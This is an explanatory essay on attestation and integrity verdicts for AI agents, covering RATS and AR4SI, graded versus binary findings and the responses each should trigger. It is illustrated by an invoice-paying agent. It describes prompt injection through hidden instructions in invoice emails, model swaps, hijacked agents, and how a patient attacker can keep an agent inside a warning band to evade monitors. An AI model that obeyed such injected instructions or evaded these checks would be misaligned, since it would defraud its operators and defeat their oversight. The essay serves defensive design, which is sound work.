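# Graded and binary integrity verdicts for AI agents, and the response each should trigger

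## What an integrity verdict is and who acts on it

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), agents differ from earlier generative AI because they act. They call outside services, run code, query databases and pass subtasks to other agents, and they need real access rights to do so. An organisation that grants these rights has usually approved a particular agent, with a specific model, set of instructions and list of tools. It later needs a way to tell whether the agent now running is still the one it approved.

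An integrity verdict is a checker's finding on whether an agent's identity, components, environment or behaviour matches what was approved. It may be binary, meaning pass or fail, or graded, with intermediate values such as a warning. A person or software must then act on the verdict by letting the agent continue, removing permissions, pausing it or shutting it down.

For example, an agent in a company's accounts department might read suppliers' emailed invoices, draft payments for a clerk to approve, and send small payments on its own up to a fixed limit. Before the company's payment service releases any money, it needs to check whether the request comes from the invoice agent that the company approved.

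### From evidence to action

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a general vocabulary for integrity checks. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how one computer can learn whether another is in its intended state. The document is informational, not a binding standard, and its examples are mostly devices such as laptops and routers, but the vocabulary also applies to AI agents with little change. The attester supplies evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result.

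A check on the invoice agent would work as follows. The machine that hosts the agent is the attester. A component on that machine measures the model, the instructions and the tools, and signs the measurements. It is isolated from the agent so that the agent cannot forge evidence about itself. The verifier compares the measurements with known-good reference values, under a policy that the verifier's owner wrote, and signs the result. The payment service, which is the relying party, receives the result, applies a separate policy that its own owner wrote, and releases or refuses the payment.

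There are therefore two policies, and different people may write them. Birkholz and colleagues describe trustworthiness as a quality of the system being examined, and trust as a choice someone makes about that system. The verifier can report that the invoice agent has an unregistered tool, but the payment service's owner decides whether the agent may still pay a small stationery bill. A read-only document archive might sensibly admit an agent that the payment service rejects. The RFC allows one machine to perform both roles, and many small deployments will probably do that. Developers can then easily write "fail" in the code when they mean "shut down", and so confuse a finding with a decision.

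Birkholz and colleagues allow the result to be either a single true-or-false value or a richer set of claims. They also leave the response open. A system that cannot show a good state might get reduced access, be taken out of service or go on a list for repair, and a bank might refuse to transact with it. Their default is that the relying party does not treat the attester as compliant until it receives an authentic result that satisfies its policy. This default suits an agent asking for access better than one that already has access and is halfway through a batch of payments when the results stop coming.

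A verdict can also go out of date. The attester can show that its evidence is recent by including a signed timestamp or by signing a random number that the verifier has just sent. Each policy sets its own maximum age for evidence. Even then, according to the RFC, the agent's state may change a moment after the measurement. A shorter limit narrows this gap but cannot remove it, and it requires more checks, which creates more chances for a check to arrive late.

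### Components, environment and behaviour

Three different things about an agent can be sound or unsound, and a check on one of them gives little information about the others.

An agent's components are the model, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the tools it can call. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built a prototype that compares the running model, a designated tool and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or text, and in practice any edit to the text changes it. They ran 14 kinds of attack in a simulated group of organisations, with five language models acting as the agent and normally 75 trials for each attack. Attacks that swapped in a different model were stopped in none of the trials with the component check off and in all of them with it on. The replacement model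 did its job, so nothing in its answers revealed the swap. For attacks that edited the system prompt, turning on the check raised the share stopped from 27% to 100%.

The perfect scores are limited evidence, because the prototype tests for equality and the attacks changed exactly what it compares. Also, in the software package that Nguyen and Husain released, the agent's host writes the report, so an attacker who controls the host can write a false report and the check will still pass.

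That is a reason to check the environment as well, meaning the machine, the operating system and any isolation around the agent. The usual tool is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which shields running code from the rest of the machine and can produce a signed measurement of what it loaded. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes one use for agents. A developer places a private agent inside a public wrapper program, which passes everything the agent receives and returns through a safety filter. With each answer, the user gets a signed document containing the enclave's measurement and a hash of the answer. The user can confirm that the filter ran by comparing the measurement with the expected value for the public wrapper.

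The user learns which code ran, but not whether that code deserves trust. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that when an agent's code is proprietary, enclave attestation alone cannot convince an outsider that the hidden code has any particular safety property. Certificates for running processes have a similar limit. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that such a certificate "authenticates the container and not the content", because it proves that a trusted process is at the other end of the connection but does not guarantee what the process will do next.

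This limit matters a great deal for agents because of prompt injection. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) defines prompt injection as an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, which may lead the agent to leak its user's data or make payments the user never asked for. Language models are vulnerable to this because they do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. For this reason, the British National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes them as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can persuade to use them.

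The invoice agent is an obvious target for prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports a case from the security company Barracuda in which an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the AI that summarised it to add a fake priority action changing a supplier's payment details. If the invoice agent obeyed such an email, it would send money to the attacker while passing every check on its components and environment. Its model would still be the approved one, its system prompt would be intact, its tools would all be registered, the enclave's measurement would be correct and the credentials would be valid.

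Nguyen and Husain's results agree with this. They say their component check does not defend against instructions hidden in data, and the share of prompt injections that failed was 51% with no defence and 52% with the check on. The resistance came from the language models themselves. Two of the five never resisted, and another resisted 93% of the time. All five were small or old by 2026 standards (they included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku), so the 51% is a poor guide to how often a current agent would resist. The finding that the check made almost no difference is more reliable, because a hash of the system prompt is the same whether or not the agent has just read an invoice containing hidden instructions. The problem is also unlikely to go away. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the centre's view that such attacks "may never be totally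 mitigated".

A behavioural check examines what the agent does. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) study supercomputing clusters and worry mainly about the "hijacked authorized agent", which an attacker controls while it still holds a legitimate user's full credentials. They propose behavioural attestation, in which each agent gets a profile, based on its task, that limits which files it may open, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may send out. Software on each machine records the agent's actions and signs the record, once a second by default, and a verifier compares the record with the profile. *Proof of Execution* (2026) has a similar aim and contrasts proof that an enclave is intact with proof that an agent's actions stayed within their authorised scope.

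Behavioural checks also have gaps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the profile, and that the check detects a violation after the agent has begun it. If the invoice agent's profile limits the size of payments but not changes of payee, a small payment to a fraudster's account breaks no limit. A substituted model that keeps to the profile would also pass, just as the one in Nguyen and Husain's simulation passed for the original until somebody compared the models directly. A company that wants to catch both the swap and the hijack therefore needs both kinds of check, and their findings will sometimes conflict.

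### Kinds of verdict

A binary verdict is either pass or fail, while a graded verdict allows at least one value between them. A multi-part verdict keeps separate findings for separate aspects of the agent, such as a pass on the model, a fail on the tools and a warning on behaviour. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI), an IETF draft by Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), proposes a multi-part verdict in which each part falls into one of four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated or none.

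Graded and multi-part verdicts are different, though people often confuse them. A verdict made up of three pass-or-fail findings is multi-part but has no middle grade. It can still support a measured response, because the relying party can see that the tools failed and the model did not, and withdraw only the tools. A single overall score of "warning" is a middle grade, but it doesn't show what to withdraw.

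Findings also differ in how much they establish. A soft warning indicator is evidence of a problem but does not establish one. For example, when a single request reads private records from two offices, Nguyen and Husain's prototype lets it through and flags it for later review, because two agents may be colluding to build a profile of somebody, but a legitimate task involving both offices would look the same. A firm failure is a finding that the agent has broken a condition the policy treats as non-negotiable. It is firm because of the policy, not only because the measurement is precise. A hash comparison can show with near certainty that a file has changed, but the cause may still be a routine update that somebody forgot to register.

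A check may produce no verdict because the evidence is missing, too old or unreadable, or because the verifier itself has malfunctioned. Voit and colleagues give separate codes to insufficient evidence, to evidence with elements that the verifier cannot evaluate, and to a malfunction of the verifier, while the RFC counts an unreachable verifier as a failure in its own right. A missing verdict should not be recorded as a warning, because a warning is a finding about the agent and the verdict may be missing only because of a fault in the checking system. Treating a missing verdict as a pass lets an attacker evade the check by blocking the reports, while treating it as a failure means that one crashed verifier can halt every agent in the company.

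### What the relying party can do

The possible responses range from writing a line in a log to cancelling the agent's keys. A false alarm is a warning or failure verdict for an agent that is sound. For each response, the table shows what the owner of the invoice agent would lose if a false alarm triggered it, and whether the owner could undo the response.

| Response | What happens to the agent | Cost if the agent was sound | Can the owner undo it? |
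|---|---|---|---|
| Log | It carries on, and a record waits for review | A reviewer's time | There is nothing to undo |
| Throttle | It works more slowly, with fewer calls or less computing power | Late payments | Yes, at once |
| Restrict | It loses particular permissions, tools or data and keeps running | Jobs that need them fail or wait | Yes, though failed jobs need a rerun |
| Downgrade | It drops to a lower level of autonomy; a clerk approves every payment | The clerk's time, on every payment | Yes, once somebody agrees to raise the level again |
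| Suspend | It pauses, with its state kept | All its work stops | Mostly; logins and deadlines may lapse in the meantime |
| Terminate | Its run ends | Unsaved work, and jobs left half done | No; a new run has to start afresh |
| Revoke credentials | Its keys and access tokens stop working | Anything else that uses the same keys also stops | Only by issuing new ones |

A response ladder is an ordered set of such responses, each tied to a verdict. Li and colleagues use one that starts with throttling and ends with termination and revoked credentials. The right order isn't always obvious, because a response that sounds milder can cost more. On the last day of the month, for example, throttling the invoice agent could cost the company more in late fees than having a clerk approve every payment.

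Restriction and downgrading are also easy to confuse. Restricting the invoice agent takes away a particular power, such as sending small payments, and leaves its reading and drafting as before, whereas downgrading it changes the terms on which it does everything. A downgrade moves an agent back down a scale like the one Kurtz and Krawiecka describe. That framework, from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, has four levels of maturity, and an agent earns autonomy through a record of trustworthy work.

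Ending an agent's run does not complete its termination until somebody has also dealt with its access tokens and any other agents it started. If the tokens still work, whoever hijacked the agent may be able to use them without it, and the other agents may still be running. Reversing a response does not undo harm that has already happened. The owner can lift a suspension in a minute, but a payment that left before the suspension may be gone for good.

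### Four findings about the invoice agent

Suppose that on one morning the company receives four findings about its agent.

- The latest signed report on the agent has expired. A network fault may have held up the new one, or somebody may be blocking it. Nguyen and Husain's prototype refuses any request that comes with an expired certificate, but a credential past its date and a late report from an agent in the middle of its work are different cases.
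- The agent has a tool that is not on the approved list. A developer may have added a currency converter on Friday and forgotten the paperwork. An attacker may equally have planted it.
- The agent has opened several hundred files in the supplier archive within a minute, far more than it normally does. Quarterly reconciliation would look like this, and so would a hijacked agent collecting data to send out.
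- The hash of the running model does not match the approved one. Here the measurement leaves almost no room for doubt. The explanation might be an update that nobody registered, or a substitution.

The company does not yet know the cause of any of them, and the next batch of payments is due at noon.

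## When a middle grade improves the decision

The company can act on a finding before it knows the cause. It needs to estimate how likely the agent is to be compromised, and roughly how much loss each response would cause if the agent were compromised and if it were sound. The best response is the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of those two losses weighted by the probability of each case.

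### Three actions and two thresholds

Suppose the company considers only three responses: letting the invoice agent continue, restricting it by taking away its power to send small payments, and terminating it. The costs below are invented and in arbitrary units, and p is the probability that the agent is compromised.

| Response | Cost if sound | Cost if compromised | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
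| Continue | 0 | 100 | 100p |
| Restrict | 2 | 20 | 2 + 18p |
| Terminate | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10p |

Restricting a compromised agent still results in a loss of 20, because the agent can keep drafting false payments and a busy clerk may approve one.

Restricting has a lower expected loss than continuing once 100p exceeds 2 + 18p, which happens at p = 2/82, or 2.4%. Terminating has a lower expected loss than restricting once 2 + 18p exceeds 10 − 10p, at p = 8/28, or 28.6%. Between those two values, restriction is the best response. If the company could only continue or terminate, it would switch at p = 10/110, or 9.1%, where the two options have the same expected loss. Restriction helps most at that point, lowering the expected loss from 9.1 to 3.6.

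This way of reasoning comes from pattern recognition, where a system that reads handwriting, for example, may decline to classify an unclear letter. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for using this option, now known as the reject option. In the simplest version, every error carries a penalty of 1, and declining carries a fixed penalty whatever the right answer is. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the system should decline whenever it is less than 80% sure of the most likely answer.

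The cost of restricting an agent depends on whether the agent is compromised. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, extended Chow's rule to this case, with a separate cost for each of the six combinations of action and true state. Hu also derived the condition under which the middle action is ever the best one. When the two correct decisions cost nothing, as in the table, the condition is that two fractions add up to less than 1: the cost of restricting a sound agent divided by the cost of terminating it, and the cost of restricting a compromised agent divided by the cost of letting it continue. Here the fractions are 2/10 and 20/100, which add up to 0.4.

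Now suppose a hijacked agent would do most of its damage by copying supplier records, so taking away small payments hardly helps. Restriction might then cost 3 if the agent is sound and 80 if it is compromised. The fractions add up to 1.1. Restriction now beats continuing only when p is above 13.0%, and beats terminating only when p is below 8.0%, so it is never the best response. The company would be wrong to restrict the agent on a warning, however accurate the warning was. A grade is useful only if some available action suits it, so a better detector would not help, but a different restriction might, such as cutting off access to the archive.

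### What a finer verdict is worth

A middle grade is worth the amount by which it lowers the expected cost. Suppose a verifier examines 1,000 agents, 50 of them compromised, with the costs in the first table. The real proportion would be far lower, but this one keeps the numbers readable.

| Verdict | Sound agents | Compromised agents | Chance of compromise | Best response | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
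| Pass | 900 | 5 | 0.6% | Continue | 500 |
| Warning | 45 | 10 | 18% | Restrict | 290 |
| Fail | 5 | 35 | 88% | Terminate | 50 |

The total is 840. If the verifier reported every warning as a fail, the best response to a fail would still be termination, and the total would rise to 1,000. If it reported every warning as a pass, the total would be 1,550. The middle grade therefore lowers the total by 160 compared with the better of the two binary options. If the company had no way to restrict an agent, it would terminate at 18%, just as it would on a fail, and the total would be 1,000 with or without the middle grade.

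The general theorem behind this is in Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). Blackwell took up the idea that one source of information is more informative than another if it lets a decision-maker do at least as well whatever the consequences of each choice. He proved that this holds whenever someone could produce the second source from the first without knowing the truth. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes this as adding randomness to the better signal. Merging grades is simpler, because anyone can turn a three-grade verdict into pass or fail. Someone who uses the verdict correctly therefore never does worse with the extra grade, but may do no better.

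A middle grade can be useful even to services that have no middle action, if they rely on the same verifier but have different costs. Suppose the document archive loses 20 by admitting a compromised agent and 10 by refusing a sound one. It should refuse an agent only when p is above one third, so it admits an agent that receives a warning. A payment service that could only accept or refuse, with the costs of continuing and terminating in the first table, would refuse the same agent. A verifier that merged the grades would impose one threshold on both services. If every relying party treated a warning like a pass, the middle grade would serve no purpose, and the AR4SI draft accordingly says that each value should be able to change an outcome.

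Blackwell's theorem compares a graded verdict with a coarser version of itself, so it doesn't show that graded checks are better than binary ones in general. It doesn't rank a behavioural monitor with five grades against a pass-or-fail hash comparison, for example, because nobody could produce the hash result from the monitor's grade. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two possible states, such as sound and compromised, one check is better for everybody only if it misses no more compromised agents than the other at every rate of false alarms. Otherwise the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

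### Why one failed check may mean little

To work out p from a failed check, the company has to know how common compromises are. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 is compromised, and the check fails 99% of compromised agents and 1% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 agents, 100 are compromised, and 99 of those fail. Another 999 of the 99,900 sound agents also fail. The chance that an agent with a failed check is compromised is therefore 99 in 1,098, or about 9%.

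Many people would guess 99% because they ignore how rare the condition is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the point to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose machines wrote a million log records a day, with two intrusions affecting ten records each. Even if the software caught every intrusion, only about two thirds of its alarms would be real if it raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 innocent records. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The detectors Axelsson reviewed are long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any check for something rare.

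An agent that fails once has a 9% chance of being compromised, and at that level the values in the first table favour restricting it. Terminating every agent that failed once would stop about ten sound agents for each compromised one. This check is binary, so a middle response can make sense even without a middle grade. By contrast, only about 1 in 99,000 agents that pass is compromised, mostly because so few agents are compromised to begin with.

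A second failed check raises the chance of compromise to about 91% if it is independent of the first, meaning that a sound agent that failed once is no more likely than any other sound agent to fail again. Of the agents that failed the first check, 98 of the 99 compromised ones also fail the second, but only 10 of the 999 sound ones do. After a second failure, the company should terminate the agent.

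Checks on the same agent are often not independent, however. If the unapproved tool is only the forgotten currency converter, every check that uses the list of approved tools will fail, and the chance of compromise will stay at about 9% even after ten failures. In a less extreme case, half the sound agents that failed once might fail again for the same reason, and the chance would rise only to about 16%, which still calls for restriction. With these numbers, a second failure justifies termination only if fewer than about a quarter of the first false alarms recur. A useful second check therefore goes wrong for different reasons than the first. If the list of tools looks wrong, the company could compare the agent's recent payments with the invoices, which doesn't depend on the approved list.

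### Letting evidence build up

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes tests that allow three decisions after each observation: accept the hypothesis, reject it, or make another observation. Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) gives accepting or rejecting a batch of goods as the most common use. The inspector chooses beforehand how much risk of each wrong decision to allow. The test then tracks the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under the other.

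The same method can combine soft warning indicators. Suppose a burst of file reading, like the one in the supplier archive, occurs in 30% of hours if the agent is compromised and in 3% if it is sound. Each burst multiplies the odds of compromise by ten. If the odds start at 1 to 999 and bursts occur in three consecutive hours, the chance of compromise rises from 0.1% to 1%, then 9%, then 50%. With the first table's costs, the company should log the first burst, restrict the agent after the second and terminate it after the third. An hour without a burst is weak evidence that the agent is sound, and multiplies the odds of compromise by about 0.72.

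All this again requires the bursts to be independent. Quarterly reconciliation could be the single innocent cause of three bursts in a row, and the company should then count them as one.

Wald's inspector can leave the goods in the warehouse while deciding, but an agent keeps working while the company gathers evidence. The company must therefore decide what the agent may do in the meantime. Restricting the agent reduces the losses from waiting, a benefit that the one-off calculation in the first table leaves out.

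The base rate also matters when checks are frequent. A check that runs once a second, like Li and colleagues', runs 86,400 times a day, so even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 gives about 9 false alarms a day for each agent. If 1 agent in 1,000 becomes compromised on a given day, there will be more than 8,000 false alarms for every real compromise. The company therefore has to compare the number of false alarms with the number of compromises it expects in a day, rather than rely on the false-alarm rate for a single check.

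A persistence rule reduces false alarms by requiring several failures before the company responds. If the company acts only on two consecutive failures, and the false alarms are independent, each agent produces a false alarm about once every three years. Slightly more than half of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because an overloaded machine that delays one reading will probably delay the next. The rule also gives an attacker an extra second, which is too little to help a human thief but enough for a program to send a payment.

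Counting failures may not be the best way to decide how long to wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* optimises the waiting time directly for cases where intruders are rare. The exact solution is hard to implement, so the paper also derives a simpler, short-sighted rule. In simulations, this rule did better than "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals, and better than a standard Bayesian policy. The simulations concern human users of a computer system, so they support the general approach more than any particular waiting time for agents.

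### Entering and leaving restriction

If the company restricted the agent whenever p was above 2.4% and released it whenever p was below, an agent whose p stayed close to 2.4% could switch back and forth all morning. Jobs fail at every switch, and somebody has to run them again.

Suppose each switch costs 1. Restricting an unrestricted agent then costs 3 + 18p, which is less than the 100p cost of leaving it unrestricted only when p is above 3.7%. Releasing a restricted agent costs 100p + 1, which is less than the 2 + 18p cost of keeping it restricted only when p is below 1.2%. Between 1.2% and 3.7%, the company should leave the agent as it is. Thermostats use the same kind of gap, which engineers call hysteresis, to stop a boiler turning on and off every few seconds. The thresholds here are rough because the calculation treats each decision as a one-off, but any switching cost pushes them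 apart.

A second reason to make release harder than entry is that a restricted agent has fewer ways to misbehave, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it is sound. If the invoice agent cannot send payments, an hour without a fraudulent payment is no evidence that it is sound. If the restriction simply expired after that hour, a hijacker could wait it out. The company therefore needs evidence that a compromised agent would probably have failed to produce. It might compare the model and instructions with the approved versions again, or have a clerk read the last few invoices for hidden commands.

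### The stakes of the next action

The loss from letting a compromised agent continue, set at 100 so far, varies greatly with what the agent is about to do. The next table repeats the calculation for three values of this loss. It assumes that restriction always prevents four fifths of the loss and that interrupting a sound agent does the same harm as before.

| Next action | Loss if compromised | Restrict above | Terminate above | Best response at p = 9% |
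|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a supplier's address | 10 | 20% | 80% | Continue |
| Send a small payment | 100 | 2.4% | 28.6% | Restrict |
| Release the noon batch | 1,000 | 0.25% | 3.8% | Terminate |

All three rows have the same verdict, but each needs a different response. A fixed rule such as "on a warning, restrict" would be too harsh for the address and too lenient for the batch. The relying party usually knows what the agent has asked to do, but the verifier usually doesn't, which is another reason to separate the finding from the decision.

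Terminating the whole agent is also a clumsy way to stop one batch of payments, since the company could hold the batch and let the agent go on reading invoices. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a similar pause that blocks the agent's next tool call without ending the task. Depending on what is missing, the agent then asks the user a specific question, makes one limited check or hands the matter to a person. They focus more on agents that lack information or authorisation than on hijacked ones, but the same pause would suit a doubtful verdict just before an irreversible step. They also argue that a written policy, tied to particular tools, should determine which actions are high-impact, so the model doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request. Such a policy is essential for a hijacked agent, because the attacker may have influenced the model's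 guess.

### An attacker who stays inside the warning band

A possible objection to grading is that attackers can exploit the middle grade. If a warning removes only a few of the agent's permissions, a patient attacker can keep the agent at that grade without ever triggering a failure.

Whether a middle grade helps an attacker depends on where the attacker can hold the company's estimate. With only two actions, the company terminates the agent when the estimate reaches 9.1%, but with three it waits until 28.6%. An attacker who can hold the estimate at 20% therefore keeps an agent that a binary scheme would have stopped. An attacker who holds it at 5% is worse off under the graded scheme, because the binary one would have left the agent with all its powers.

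The objection gets stronger the longer the restriction lasts. If a hijacked agent does 20 units of harm a day while restricted, it does 140 in a week, which is more than the loss of 100 that the company wanted to avoid. The first table counts the loss from restriction only once, so it justifies a short restriction but not an indefinite one.

One reply is to let warnings accumulate. An attacker who causes a burst of file reading in 30% of hours will then soon push the estimate past the threshold for termination. But about seven quiet hours cancel out one burst, so an attacker who knows the rule can slow down to one burst every eighth hour and continue indefinitely, at four times the rate of a sound agent. The company could stop giving credit for quiet hours, but sound agents also produce bursts, in 3% of hours. If the company terminated every agent at its third burst, however far apart the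 bursts were, it would terminate a sound agent about every four days.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds up risk across an agent's whole task, because a series of permitted actions can still do harm. For example, hidden instructions might make an agent restart a service repeatedly, which keeps the service offline even though each restart is permitted. The system blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool outside the approved list. It also counts the agent's tool calls, its calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text it processes. If one of these counts exceeds a threshold, the system holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider.

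By default, Du and colleagues set each threshold at the level that 95% of past harmless runs stayed within, so about 1 harmless run in 20 should exceed any one threshold. If 1 run in 1,000 were an attack, then even if every attack exceeded the threshold, a run that triggered a warning would have only about a 2% chance of being an attack, so a mild response is reasonable. After each warning, however, RATION multiplies the threshold by 1.5 to avoid interrupting the agent repeatedly at the same level of activity. After six warnings, the threshold is more than eleven times its original value. This suits a long but honest task, but is the opposite of what the company needs against someone who deliberately stays in the warning band. Protection against that person has to come from the explicit limits, which don't loosen.

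RATION reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of four benchmarks. That result combines the effects of the firm blocks and the soft warnings, so it doesn't show how much the warnings contributed.

A time limit is a better answer to the patient attacker. The company could suspend any restricted agent that nobody has cleared with fresh evidence within, say, four hours. The attacker would then have at most four hours inside the band, however carefully the agent behaved. The limit would also suspend sound agents whose warnings arrive when no clerk is free to look at them, and someone who only wanted to disrupt the company could cause warnings on purpose to get agents suspended. These drawbacks are probably worth accepting for an agent that handles money, but probably not for one that summarises newsletters.

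### Costs and error rates

Theory can be used to calculate thresholds from costs and error rates, but those inputs have to be estimated separately. The costs may be easier to estimate because only their ratios matter, so multiplying all of them by ten doesn't change the thresholds. A middle action can also remain useful even if the cost estimates are far off. If restriction costs 20 for a compromised agent, it is still the best response for some values of p as long as it costs less than 8 for a sound one. Hu warns, though, that people can often estimate the costs of the two errors from experience, while the costs of the middle option are generally unknown. For the invoice agent, somebody has to find out what a hijacked agent could still do after losing its power to send payments.

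Mistakes about the base rate are more serious. If 1 agent in 1,000 is compromised, an agent that fails the check that detects 99% of compromised agents and fails 1% of sound ones has a 9% chance of being compromised. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 1% and the agent should continue. If it is 1 in 100, the chance is 50% and the company should terminate the agent. Axelsson called his probabilities "subjective at present" and wanted future work to measure them.

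The 99% is uncertain too. Tests can measure how often a guardrail catches the attacks in a test set, but an attacker can choose a different attack. In the largest evaluation that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors. The base rate can also rise suddenly if criminals discover that a particular kind of agent is easy to hijack. A company with one invoice agent and no known compromises has very little evidence for choosing between a base rate of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 10,000.

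## How attestation standards encode grades

The company can set a threshold for acting on a warning only if it knows what the verifier's warnings mean. If one firm sells the verifier and another runs the payment service, they need a shared code. The AR4SI draft by Voit and colleagues proposes one. It defines eight claims about an attester, gives each claim a number in one of four tiers, and includes a sample procedure for acting on the numbers.

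### Eight claims

Each claim is the verifier's conclusion about one aspect of the attester. Voit and colleagues call the claims from a single appraisal a trustworthiness vector. The table lists the values they define for each claim.

| Claim | Affirming | Warning | Contraindicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| instance-identity | 2: recognised, not known to be compromised | No specific value | 96: recognised but untrustworthy; 97: unrecognised, though the verifier should know it |
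| hardware | 2: genuine and supported | 32: genuine, with known vulnerabilities | 96: recognised but untrustworthy; 97: unrecognised, though the verifier should know it |
| configuration | 2: approved; 3: no known vulnerabilities | 32: known vulnerabilities; 36: security-relevant parts unavailable to the verifier | 96: unacceptable vulnerabilities |
| executables | 2: only approved programs loaded, during and after start-up; 3: the same, during start-up only | 32: all recognised, some with known flaws; 33: some unrecognised | 96: programs that the verifier rules out |
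| file-system | 2: only approved files | 32: unrecognised files | 96: files that the verifier rules out |
| runtime-opaque | 2: memory encrypted and hidden from the operating system | 32: memory closed to other programs but not to the machine's administrator | 96: memory unacceptably visible |
| storage-opaque | 2: stored secrets encrypted with hardware-protected keys | 32: encrypted without such keys | 96: some secrets unencrypted |
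| sourced-data | 2: all essential data from attested sources in good standing | 32: data from unattested sources, or from sources with warnings | 96: data from contraindicated sources |

An unfamiliar program gets a warning, but an unfamiliar chip is rated contraindicated if the verifier should recognize it. Voit and colleagues don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that programs change far more often than chips, so an unfamiliar program is more likely to have an innocent cause.

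Most of these warnings mark a known, moderate weakness that is tolerable for some purposes. For example, the verifier may know for certain that a machine encrypts its secrets without hardware-protected keys. Value 33 for executables is in the same tier, but it marks an unrecognised program, which may be harmless or may be an attack. The format doesn't express probabilities, so a company that wants to know how often a 33 turns out to be a compromise has to keep its own records.

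The sourced-data claim concerns information from outside, but it would not help detect prompt injection in the invoice agent. The agent reads emails from suppliers whose systems nobody attests, so it would receive a 32, a warning, every day, whether or not that day's invoices contained hidden instructions. A warning that is equally common for sound and hijacked agents does not change the odds that an agent has been compromised.

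None of the eight claims describes what an agent does, so when the invoice agent opens several hundred files in a minute, the verifier cannot report it in the vector. Voit and colleagues do, however, allow later documents to add claims.

### One number for each claim

The verifier writes each claim as a signed 8-bit integer, which is a whole number from −128 to 127.

| Tier | Standard values | A vendor's own values |
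|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0 and 1 | None |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 |

These ranges cover all 256 possible values, half of which are warnings, though the draft defines only a few so far. Some values apply to every claim. The values 31, 95 and 127 give a generic reason for affirming, warning and contraindicating, respectively, and 99 means the evidence failed cryptographic validation.

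The numbers are codes, not scores, so 33 for executables is not one point worse than 32. A policy that accepted every value below 32 would also wrongly accept the negative value −97, which is contraindicated.

The tiers help software handle unfamiliar codes. If a vendor introduces −40 for a new concern, a relying party that doesn't recognize the code can still treat it as a warning.

Each claim holds a single value, so a verifier that finds several faults has to choose one. It must assign a contraindicated value if any applies, otherwise a warning value, and otherwise an affirming value. Within each tier, it must prefer a standard value to a vendor's own. It may assign 0 or −1 only if nothing in those three tiers applies. (This last step omits the value 1, probably by oversight.) Suppose the invoice agent's machine runs both a program with a known flaw and the unregistered currency converter.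 Values 32 and 33 then both fit the executables claim, and the verifier should report whichever fits better. The relying party will not learn about the other fault unless the verifier attaches extra evidence.

Working from the worst tier down keeps a good finding from hiding a bad one, but verifiers using the same code definitions may still disagree about what is contraindicated. If the hash of the running model doesn't match the approved one, one verifier might treat the model as an unrecognised object and report 33, while another reports 96 for the same agent. Voit and colleagues expect a verifier to publish the types of evaluation it performs, but leave the proof and the detailed logic outside the draft's scope.

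Voit and colleagues deliberately kept the list of values short. They argue that if they standardised values that could not change an outcome, implementers would have to guess what those values were for, and their guesses would be incompatible. They also want explicit definitions, because a verifier without them would not make the hard decisions and would instead send raw data that the relying party could not interpret.

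### What "none" covers

The draft's none tier includes codes for three problems with different remedies. If the evidence is insufficient (0), the company might ask the agent's machine for more. If the verifier cannot evaluate some elements (1), the company might update the verifier, and if the verifier malfunctions (−1), the company might call whoever runs it. A relying party that reads only the tier cannot tell which remedy it needs.

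Voit and colleagues want a relying party to treat a missing claim exactly like a 0, but a claim can be missing either because it doesn't apply to that kind of machine or because the verifier stopped early. In the draft's example for machines with a security chip, the verifier stops without examining the programs or files if the hardware is rated neither "affirming" nor "warning".

Some gaps in the evidence are assigned to other tiers. If the verifier cannot inspect security-relevant parts of the configuration, it reports a warning (36), even though it has found nothing wrong with them. Evidence that fails cryptographic validation is contraindicated (99), whether an attacker forged it or a fault corrupted it in transit.

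### The sample decision procedure

In the draft's sample procedure, the relying party first checks the result's signatures, the random number that it sent, and the time since the evidence was fresh. If a check fails, or if that time is long or uncertain, the relying party continues with an empty vector, so a forged result and a late one lead to the same decision.

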